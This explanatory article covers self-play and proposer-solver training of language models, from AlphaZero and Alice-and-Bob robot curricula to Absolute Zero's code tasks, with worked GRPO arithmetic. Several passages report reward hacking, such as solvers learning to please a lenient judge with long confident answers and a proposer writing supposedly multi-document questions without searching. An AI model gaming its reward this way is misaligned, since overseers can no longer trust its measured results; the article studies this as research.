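# Self-play and proposer–solver training beyond domains with verifiable answers

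## How a model can train on tasks it sets itself

Self-play trains a machine-learning model on practice it generates itself instead of examples that people have prepared. It became well known through game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In proposer–solver training, a form of self-play, a language model writes tasks, attempts them, and learns from the results.

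Training a model on tasks it sets itself is attractive because nobody has to write them. Developers usually teach a language model to reason by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem and receives a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This requires many questions with known answers, which people have had to compile. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), whose *Absolute Zero* system trains on code tasks it creates, argue that good human-written problems will run short. They add, more speculatively, that a model that surpasses people may have little left to learn from such problems.

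Task-writers also provide a way to judge attempts, so a model that trains without them still needs one. A few lines of code can check the product of two numbers, but no such program exists for a business plan or an essay, and it is far from obvious what could take its place.

### The roles

The *proposer* is the model, or the role of a model, that generates training tasks, and the *solver* is the one that attempts them. The proposer is also called the challenger, questioner or conjecturer, and the solver is also called the reasoner or prover. Often a single network fills both roles, with a separate prompt for each. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one complete try at a task, and the *solve rate* is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed.

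A *verifier* is a procedure that decides by rule whether an attempt is correct, such as a Python interpreter, a proof checker, or the rules of a game. Where no rule can decide, a *judge*, which is a language model or a learned reward model, has to score the attempt. The judge may use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. Each criterion is marked met or unmet, and the weighted total is the score. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses "verifier" more broadly, for anything that supplies feedback, including the model being trained. The narrower sense is more useful here because rules and models fail in different ways.

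The main risk of using a judge is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If a judge slightly overrates long, confident answers, the solver will learn to produce them over thousands of training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a prominent reasoning model, reports that the developers used only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic because they had seen reward hacking with learned reward models in large-scale training. Rules can also be exploited (a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests), but flaws in a rule are usually easier to find and fix.

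That policy works only where rules exist. An *open-ended task* has many acceptable results and no single correct answer. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *J-Zero* that research on self-improving models has made most of its progress in domains with a verifier.

### One round of training

Most systems repeat some version of the same round. *CompassPlay* (2026) sets it out in general form, and Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, add an explicit filtering step. With a simple coding task it goes like this:

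1. **Propose.** The proposer receives a prompt, often with some earlier tasks as examples, and writes a short Python function and an input. The task is to predict the output.
2. **Filter.** A *gate* admits or rejects the task. Pu and colleagues run the program twice and admit the task only if it finishes without error and gives the same output both times. That output becomes the answer key.
3. **Attempt.** The solver answers the question several times, independently. Four attempts are enough for an illustration; Pu and colleagues use 16.
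4. **Score.** The verifier compares each answer with the key and gives 1 or 0. If one of the four is right, the solve rate is 0.25.
5. **Update.** The solver's reward is the correctness of its answers. The proposer's reward is computed from the solve rate. An optimiser updates both roles, and the next round begins with slightly different models.

The gate selects which tasks the solver trains on, and the reward then determines how the parameters change on those tasks. A low reward may discourage the proposer from writing similar tasks, but without a gate, the task that received the low reward is still used for training.

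Early gains from loops of this kind often level off and sometimes reverse, as Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. The worst case, called *collapse*, is a lasting fall in real performance, often while the training reward is still rising.

### From scores to learning

Step 5 hides the arithmetic that connects a task's difficulty to its use in training. Many of these systems rely on group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces answers that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and takes the average score of the group of attempts as the expectation. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

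advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the four scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure; their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The optimiser makes the successful answer more likely and the other three less likely. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares gets +1.5 and −0.5, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

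If all four scores are equal, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task. This happens whether the attempts were all right or all wrong.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for scores of 0 and 1. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the update on that task is a direction (towards the correct answers and away from the incorrect ones) multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores, √(k(G − k))/G. This is largest when the attempts split evenly. They also calculate how often all the scores in a group are equal, which makes the update zero. For groups of four attempts, their formula gives a chance of about 81 per cent if the solver gets the task right one time in twenty, and one in eight if it gets the task right half the time. Applying the same reasoning to some 215,000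 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they find that 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would produce no update.

A proposer that can aim at the right difficulty would avoid much of that waste, so designers usually reward it for tasks of medium difficulty. They disagree about which solve rate should earn the most. Zhao and colleagues set the reward to 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate, and to 0 when *s* is 0 or 1. R-Zero, which has no verifier and treats the solver's majority answer as correct, uses a reward that peaks when *s* is one half. Yu and colleagues write it as 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, minus a penalty for repeated questions. For four attempts, the two rewards are as follows.

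| Successes out of 4 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Size factor of the update | Proposer's reward, Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward, R-Zero (before deduction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.433 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice by giving a flat reward of 1 to any task on which some but not all of the attempts agree. All these designs give no reward at the extremes. Between the extremes, R-Zero's reward follows the size of the update, while Absolute Zero's favours harder tasks. But a larger update is not necessarily more useful, and GRPO's arithmetic does not measure usefulness.

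### What a verifier supplies

When a training loop has a verifier, it takes little extra work to prove that a task can be done, score each attempt correctly, and get some evidence that the task is worth learning. An open-ended loop has no verifier, so all three have to come from other sources.

In the coding example, showing that the task can be done takes almost no extra work, because the interpreter has already produced the answer before the solver sees the question. In theorem proving, a single accepted proof shows that the statement is provable, but a run of failures doesn't show whether the statement is false or the solver is weak. A proposer of open-ended tasks can easily ask for the impossible, such as an analysis of figures that nobody has collected. The rule that gives no reward at a solve rate of zero might not exclude such tasks, because a judge that gives partial credit could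 score the attempts 0.3 for clear prose. An impossible task would then look hard and therefore valuable.

A correct score is harder to replace. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no reason to trust an answer supplied by the proposer over the solver's, because both usually start from the same model and are prone to the same errors. It helps when a solution is easier to check than to produce. Running tests on a program is easier than writing a correct one, so in their coding experiments the proposer writes the tests. In arithmetic the difference is small, so they use a *self-consistency reward*, which scores an answer by whether it agrees with the majority of the solver's other answers to the same question. This works only where answers can match. Two good essays on the same subject will not, so open-ended work still needs a judge, which the model can learn to hack.

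Even an exact verifier gives only a hint, through the solve rate, of whether a task is worth learning. Two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills. *CompassPlay* tests how much this matters by keeping the coding loop of Absolute Zero and changing only the proposer's reward, so that it favours tasks that push the solver's parameters in the same direction as a small set of reference problems. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain looks real but small. The mathematics gain is less certain, because each method had only three runs and the mathematics results varied by nearly three points between runs.

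In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) audited a system that trains search agents on questions meant to need several documents. They retrained it on two base models and found that the proposer had written more than 80 per cent of the supposedly multi-document questions without searching for anything. Most of the answers were already in the passage the proposer had started from. The difficulty reward could not detect this, because a question can be hard for the current solver without exercising the skill it was meant to train. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a related failure. Without the model that judges the quality of proposed problems, the proposer drifted into writing degenerate problems that did not help the solver.

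Measuring solve rates also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate task needs several full attempts. Qian and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with one that needs no attempts and simplified how the proposer builds its questions, which together cut the proposer's training time more than sevenfold. Their search tasks are short, and measuring solve rates takes more compute when tasks are longer.

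### A task that takes weeks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the usual measure of task length, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, the research organisation behind the measure, notes on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the horizon is not how long an agent runs, since agents often finish faster than people. It also notes that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. In a long task, in METR's sense, the later parts depend on what happened in the earlier ones.

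Suppose a maker of heat pumps commissions a market study to decide whether to enter the Polish market. After three weeks, it wants a written report, a spreadsheet model of demand and costs over five years, a comparison of competitors and a recommendation. Professionals routinely do work of this kind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from real tasks in 44 occupations, each consisting of a request and a finished product. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and the longest take up to several weeks.

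Rule-based software can check that the heat-pump study's spreadsheet adds up and that its cited sources exist. It cannot confirm the demand forecast, whose accuracy will be known only after the training run is over, or judge whether the recommendation is sensible. Experts are an imperfect substitute. In *GDPval*, each comparison of finished products took them over an hour on average, and two experts agreed on which was better 71 per cent of the time.

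GRPO creates additional problems for tasks this long. Estimating a solve rate from four attempts requires four complete studies. In the basic form of the method, every token (fragment of text) in a study also receives the same advantage. If one study in four is acceptable, everything in it gets +1.73, including a misread tariff in the first week that happened to do no harm. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step separately, but a judge must then decide in the first week whether the market definition should include air conditioners.

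## AlphaZero: games whose rules decide the winner

Go and chess avoid most of these difficulties because their rules determine who won. This allowed DeepMind to train two programs entirely on games they played against themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In each program, one network plays both sides, and each side's moves set the problem the other has to solve, so there is no separate proposer.

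Even Go needed adjusted rules before a computer could score it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who has been rebuilding AlphaGo, explains that human players stop when they agree that the game is over and on who controls each area. Go programs instead use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which an algorithm can apply without the players' agreement.

### Learning from search

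In both programs, a neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. Before each move, a Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for AlphaGo Zero. A simulation starts from the current position and at each step follows the move with the highest value of

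Q + U, where U is proportional to p ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and N is the number of simulations that have taken it. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as likely and shifts towards those with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that estimate to update Q for every move that led there.

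AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, and AlphaZero ran 800 during training. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules give the outcome *z*, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess and shogi, 0 for a draw. For every position in the game, training then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

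plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part pulls the estimate towards the real outcome. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rates the position at 0.2. The search runs 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 simulations on them, so the search probabilities π are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The player wins the game. The first part of the loss is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is 1.10, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched π. Training raises the probability the network gives the second move, so the next search starts from a better guess.

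This method depends on the search choosing better moves than the network alone, and in Go the difference is very large. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

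### Training scale and match results

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. The program then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network predicted them more accurately than the self-play network did, but the self-play program was beating it within a day of training.

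AlphaZero dropped the parts specific to Go, such as using the board's symmetry to multiply the training data by eight. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi. In 100 chess games at one minute per move, AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

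A year later, the same team ran a longer test, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero. Five thousand of Google's specialised processors generated practice games, while 16 newer ones trained the networks. The cost has since fallen a lot, and Jang estimates that building a strong Go program today takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

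DeepMind used the same learning method to train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Why self-play works in these games

Chess, Go and two-player poker are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a *minimax* strategy, which secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. If the players alternate sides, that result is at least break-even, so nobody can beat the strategy on average. In rock–paper–scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each option a third of the time.

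Self-play can find such a strategy. Lecture slides from MIT describe the standard set-up, in which two learning algorithms play each other over and over. The argument uses *regret*, the extra payoff per round that a player would have earned with the best single fixed strategy. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's regret exceeds a small number ε, and that the first player's average payoff is *g*. Then:

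- the best possible payoff against the second player's average strategy is at most g + ε;
- the worst possible payoff of the first player's average strategy is at least g − ε.

The value of the game (the payoff under minimax play) lies between these two numbers, which are at most 2ε apart. So the first player's average strategy guarantees a result within 2ε of the best possible guarantee, and as regret shrinks, the average strategies approach minimax. This works because the second player's payoff is exactly −g. If both players can gain or both can lose, one number no longer describes both results, and the argument fails.

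The guarantee covers average strategies, so a program that trains only to beat its latest version can still go in circles, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a large neural network will reach low regret. AlphaZero's success is therefore an experimental result, though the theory makes it less surprising. Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

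Self-play also supplies a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. The program plays an equally strong copy of itself, so each side should win about equally often. The proposer rewards described earlier are formulas meant to produce the same medium difficulty. In Go, harder games also serve the purpose of training, which is to make the program able to beat stronger opponents.

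### Cooperation and more than two players

When AlphaZero was new, some researchers doubted that its methods would spread. Quanta Magazine (2018) quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called games "a very, very unusual thing", and Noam Brown, then a doctoral student, who thought the field had neglected hidden information. Cooperation and additional players have turned out to be bigger barriers than hidden information. Brown's poker programs beat the world's best players with strategies close to minimax, even though poker players cannot see each other's cards.

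In a cooperative game, a program trained by self-play can score perfectly with its own copy but fail with a different partner. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One program might learn to keep left and another to keep right. They would crash if paired, and more practice with their own copies would not reveal the problem. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites experiments with the cooperative games Hanabi and Overcooked in which self-play strategies often failed with other partners.

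A strategy that is in equilibrium with copies of itself no longer guarantees a good result against other players when a zero-sum game has three or more players. If three people divide a prize by majority vote, for example, any two of them can leave the third with nothing, however well the third plays. Self-play can still produce strong programs for such games, including one that has beaten experts at many-player poker.

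Brown, who now works at OpenAI, describes running into this with Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). He first looked for an equilibrium strategy, as in poker, and found that it worked poorly. A good player had to model the others and adapt to how they played. He compares this to switching to French when you join a table where everyone is speaking it.

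He sees the same obstacle in language-model training. He says large language models have so far followed AlphaGo's path, from imitating human data to spending more computation on each answer, so self-play looks like the natural next step. But self-play was appealing in Go because it led to minimax, which was what the developers wanted. Mathematics has no opponent to beat. One model could act as an opponent by setting hard questions for another, but it could then ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers. Practising such difficult multiplication would not make the second model a better mathematician.

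This objection still holds if the proposer earns no reward when every attempt fails. The proposer could shorten the numbers until the solver got half the products right. The questions would have exact answers and an ideal solve rate, but they would still be multiplication drills. The problem is worse when the two roles are not symmetric, as in most of the systems that follow.

Brown's doubts are about self-play, not the lack of a verifier. In the same interview, he cites OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes researched reports, as proof that models can do well on tasks without an easily verifiable measure of success, though OpenAI is his employer.

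### Deal or No Deal

Liao and colleagues tested directly how much the type of game matters. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, each of which has a private value to each player. They discuss the division in ordinary English and then submit proposals in secret. If the proposals match, each player scores the value of the items received, up to 10 points. Otherwise both score zero. The researchers changed the goal by setting each player's reward to

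own score + λ × the other player's score

With λ = 0 the game keeps its original mixture of conflict and cooperation. With λ = 1 it is fully cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is zero-sum.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated by then. In each round, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds and tested the mixed and cooperative models with crowdworkers, who earned money for every point.

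| Version and partner | Average score before | Best average score after | Games ending in agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Mixed, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

When the model played with a copy of itself, scores rose 14-fold in the mixed game and 17-fold in the cooperative one. More surprisingly, much of the improvement carried over to games with people, which the driving example gives reason to doubt. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to develop habits that only its copy shares, or that a model trained on text by many people has in effect already trained with many partners.

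The increase was large in large part because the model started so low. Untrained GPT-3.5 rarely reached a valid deal with its copy, while GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 without any training on the game. Nearly all of the gain came from reaching more agreements, and the model also made fewer impossible or contradictory offers. In mixed games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds. Fine-tuning on 300 human games raised the score with people from 0.7 to 4.8, and adding self-play raised it by at most about one more point. So self-play taught the model to follow the rules and complete a deal, but there is little sign that it taught the model to negotiate.

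The zero-sum version did worst, although it was the only one with a minimax guarantee. The model learned to agree with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The rules help explain why the guarantee means so little here, since they allow a minimax strategy that is useless for negotiation. A player who always claims every item can never lose, because either the proposals clash and both players get zero, or the other player gets nothing.

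The experiment therefore weakens the view that self-play fails whenever cooperation matters, but it does not refute Brown's main point. It also provides little evidence about open-ended work, because the game computed every score exactly. Liao and colleagues expect real applications to need learned evaluators instead.

Later researchers have tried to use competitive games to train models for other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains one language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, and reports gains of up to 10 per cent across eight reasoning benchmarks. This approach keeps the exact scoring of a game, but what the model learns may not be useful elsewhere.

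### A target for every move

AlphaZero had another advantage, unrelated to opponents. In a Go game of 200 moves, the search produces 200 training targets, each showing how to change the move probabilities in one position. A language model trained only on outcomes might write 100,000 tokens and receive one mark, right or wrong. Discussing this contrast with Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel says that with simple reinforcement learning, it is unclear which of those tokens led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests a strictly better action at every move.

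"Strictly" is too strong, since Silver and colleagues claim only that the search usually picks much stronger moves. AlphaZero also partly shares the problem, because its estimate *v* learns from the final result. The position after a blunder is still labeled a win if the player goes on to win. That error affects the estimate and averages out over millions of games. The move probabilities are trained toward a separate target from the search, and basic GRPO has no equivalent.

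AlphaZero's search is hard to apply to language models. In Go there are at most 362 possible moves, the rules immediately determine the next position, and the network has learned to evaluate positions from millions of games with a known winner. A search over the heat-pump study would have to predict what a distributor in Kraków would say if the agent called, and estimate how good the finished report would be. Learning to make that estimate would require many completed studies with reliable scores.

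## Asymmetric self-play: robots that set goals by reaching them first

Most physical tasks, such as opening a door or stacking blocks, have no opponent and no winner, so a program that practises them alone needs another source of tasks and another way to tell whether it has succeeded. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, get both from a game in which one agent does something and a second agent has to repeat or undo it.

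The two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate parameters and take turns controlling the same body, such as a figure in a maze or a simulated robot. Alice, the proposer, takes a series of actions and ends her turn with a special stop action. In the *repeat* version, the environment then resets to where Alice started, and Bob, the solver, has to reach the state in which she stopped. In the *reverse* version, the environment doesn't reset, and Bob has to return it to the state in which Alice started. If Alice opened a door, Bob must open it too in the repeat version and close it in the reverse version. He receives the target state but not Alice's actions.

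### Why the shortest unsolved task pays best

Both rewards depend on time. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, then

Bob's reward = −γ t_B

Alice's reward = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. The two turns together may last at most t_Max steps. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that Alice left him, t_Max − t_A.

Bob loses a little reward with every step, so he learns to finish quickly. Alice gets a reward when Bob takes longer than she did, but her own steps reduce that reward. In one of the experiments, the agents move through a maze with a light switch, a door and a switch that unlocks the door. The limit is 80 steps and γ is 0.1. With those settings, five hypothetical tasks would give the following rewards.

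| Bob's ability at the task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it as fast as Alice | 6 | 6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Does it slowly | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Cannot do it | 16 | fails, counted as 64 | 4.8 | −6.4 |
| Cannot do it | 30 | fails, counted as 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| Cannot do it | 45 | fails, counted as 35 | 0 | −3.5 |

Bob fails the last three tasks, but the shortest of them gives Alice more than twice the reward of the next shortest. Whenever Bob fails, each extra step Alice takes lowers her reward by 2γ, and she gets nothing for a task that takes her more than half the time limit. Her best choice is therefore the quickest task that Bob cannot finish, which will usually lie just beyond his current ability. This is not always so, because the formula measures difficulty only in Alice's steps. A three-step move that needed perfect timing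 would give her an even larger reward.

Unlike the language-model proposers described earlier, Alice gets the most reward when the solver fails. In the repeat version, this doesn't reward her for setting impossible tasks, because she has just done the task herself.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, had already proposed searching for the simplest problem that a program cannot yet solve. His method looks for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time. It accepts the pair only after showing that the old solver fails the task, that the changed solver succeeds, and that the changed solver can still do every earlier task. The last condition prevents forgetting, which the Alice-and-Bob rewards do not, but retesting old skills may take up much of the computing time.

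### What equilibrium guarantees, and what happened in training

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a simple world, Bob must know the quickest way from any state to any other once neither agent can improve while the other stays the same. They assume a finite number of states, predictable results for every action, and a lookup table for Bob's policy. When neither agent can improve, Alice's reward must be zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve by taking the quickest route. Bob also cannot be slow on a task that Alice never sets, because Alice could then improve by setting it and taking the quickest route herself, which would earn her a positive reward.

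Like the minimax theorem, this result describes a possible end point but does not show that training will reach it. Because real learning algorithms change a policy a little at a time, the guarantee covers only tasks that Alice sometimes sets, and with neural networks there is no guarantee. When the agents controlled a simulated swimming worm, Alice tended to stop on one side, so she mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

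*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports worse results from adapting the method to a maze with continuous movements, where Alice chose Bob's starting positions. Alice often got stuck on poor choices, and Bob did very badly. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues had also seen Alice get stuck.

Their own results were still encouraging. In most experiments, they mixed the game with ordinary training on a target task that had its own reward. In the maze, the target task was to reach a flag behind a closed door, starting with the light off. Alice's tasks grew from changing one object to changing two and then three, whereas an Alice that acted at random never changed more than one. Bob learned to reach the flag much faster than he did without the game. On two standard control problems, the method performed about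 as well as the leading techniques for encouraging exploration.

These comparisons count only the steps taken on the target task, not those taken in practice with Alice. In one version of the worm experiment, that practice made up 75 per cent of each training batch. The method clearly reduced the practice needed on the target task, but the results do not show that it reduced computation.

### A robot arm that learns from Alice's path

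OpenAI's robotics team dropped the target task and trained on self-play alone. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), a simulated arm with a gripper had to rearrange objects on a table to match a given arrangement.

Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps (100 in the block experiments), and the final arrangement becomes the goal. The episode ends if nothing has moved or an object has fallen off the table. Otherwise, Bob tries to reach the goal in his own copy of the simulation, starting from the same arrangement as Alice. He succeeds when every object is within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its place in the goal. An episode has up to five goals, and once Bob fails one, the rest count as failures too.

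Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. She loses 3 if an object lies outside the area the arm can reach and the camera can see. Bob gets 1 point for each object in place and 5 for completing the arrangement. Alice's reward no longer depends on time, though a version with the earlier time-based reward performed about as well. The fixed length of her turn may already keep her goals from becoming too remote.

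When Bob fails, the researchers also use Alice's path as a lesson. They label it with the goal it led to and train Bob to imitate her actions:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.5 × imitation loss

The imitation loss falls as Bob becomes more likely to act as Alice did. Once an action is 20 per cent more likely than it was when Bob collected the data, making it more likely still does not lower the loss further. This limit keeps a few demonstrations from changing Bob too abruptly. If Bob succeeds, the researchers discard Alice's path, because she may have reached the goal by accident or by a clumsy route. If he fails, he can still learn from her solution, whereas a GRPO group in which every attempt scores zero provides no training signal.

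### Results on unseen goals

Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on hand-designed tasks that they had kept out of training. In tasks with one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack them. The researchers also trained comparison programs directly on these four tasks, several with hand-designed curricula. Even the program with every available aid never learned to pick up or stack blocks.

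A larger run used camera images, up to ten objects of varied shapes, and 256 GPUs for each agent. After this training, Bob could do many tasks with objects he had never seen, including some a person might want done, such as setting a table. He still struggled to trap rolling balls, fit curved pieces into a rainbow, and stack more than three blocks.

The researchers then removed one component at a time and repeated the tests with blocks.

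| Component removed | Effect on the unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Alice's path | Bob failed every task completely |
| Limit on the imitation update | Slightly slower learning of lifting and stacking, some instability |
| Rule of imitating only after a failure | Noticeable instability in flipping |
| Several goals per episode (one instead of five) | Much slower and less stable learning |

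The first row weakens the comparison with hand-designed curricula, because they included no demonstrations to imitate and self-play also failed without them. The experiment shows that self-play combined with demonstrations works, but not that Alice chooses better goals than a person would. Testing that would require adding demonstrations to the hand-designed curricula too.

### Proving a task possible by doing it

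Alice's turn proves that the task can be done, and the state she leaves behind serves as the answer key. Scoring Bob only requires comparing the state he reaches with hers, so nobody has to write an answer and no model has to judge one. Chen and colleagues trace their language-model method back to Alice and Bob, but it lacks this advantage because its proposer writes arithmetic and algebra questions without solving them.

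The reverse version gives a weaker guarantee. Alice shows that the end state can be reached from the start, but some actions can't be undone, so Bob may have no way back. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore use this version only where actions are at least nearly reversible. Both versions also limit where training can happen. The robot arm had to learn in simulation because Bob must start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice.

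Other systems keep the demonstration but change what the proposer must demonstrate. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), a teacher proposes traffic scenarios in which a student crashes, and the teacher earns a reward for getting through the same scenario without a collision when it controls every vehicle. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents by having the proposer carry out its own task and save the states it reaches.

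### Which goals the method can set

A program must be able to check whether Bob's result matches Alice's. This is easy for blocks on a table but was harder in the strategy game StarCraft, where Sukhbaatar and colleagues found it almost impossible to reproduce a game state exactly. They had to decide which parts of the game mattered, and reduced each state to five numbers covering mineral supplies and four kinds of units and buildings. Bob succeeded if each of his numbers was at least as high as Alice's.

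A similar list would not work for the heat-pump study. A proposer could prove that a study can be written by writing one, but equally good studies can differ, so comparing another study with the proposer's would reward resemblance instead of quality.

Alice also cannot set a goal she cannot reach. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, point out that this wastes many episodes early in training, when Alice knows little and keeps proposing simple goals. She may sometimes set a goal beyond her usual ability by luck, because she needs to reach it only once. But luck is unlikely to produce a result that depends on a long series of correct decisions.

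Du and colleagues loosen the limit further by separating the proposer from the demonstrator. Their system has two solvers and two goal generators. Each generator favors one solver, and its reward is that solver's score minus the other's. If a goal is impossible and both solvers score zero, neither generator gains anything. A generator can therefore propose goals that no agent has reached yet, but there is no longer proof in advance that those goals are possible. On various simulated control tasks, this system handled goals outside its training range better than the Alice and Bob method did.

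A goal that Alice can reach and a program can check may still be useless as practice. In the maze, Bob had to turn on the light to reach the flag, so practice helped only if it included turning on lights. The repeat version worked well when the light was off at the start of half the practice episodes, but poorly when it was off at the start of only 30 per cent, because Bob then usually began with the light already on. The reverse version did well even at 30 per cent, because Alice tended to turn the light off and Bob had to turn it back on.

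Alice's reward was the same in both versions and did not depend on the flag. Designers can penalise unwanted goals, as *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) notes, but then a person has to decide in advance which goals are worth practising.

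## Absolute Zero: code tasks checked by running the code

Running a program produces an answer key for questions about code, just as Alice's turn did for Bob. Zhao and colleagues used this idea in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, released in May 2025. A single language model writes short Python programs, answers questions about them and learns from the results, while a Python interpreter checks the answers.

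### Three kinds of question

Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Hiding one of the three creates a question:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that produces the output counts as correct.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program.

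For deduction and abduction tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction tasks, it takes a program from the store of earlier tasks and writes ten new inputs and a description of the program. The solver sees only five of the ten input-output pairs but has to get all ten right, so it cannot pass by listing the answers it has seen.

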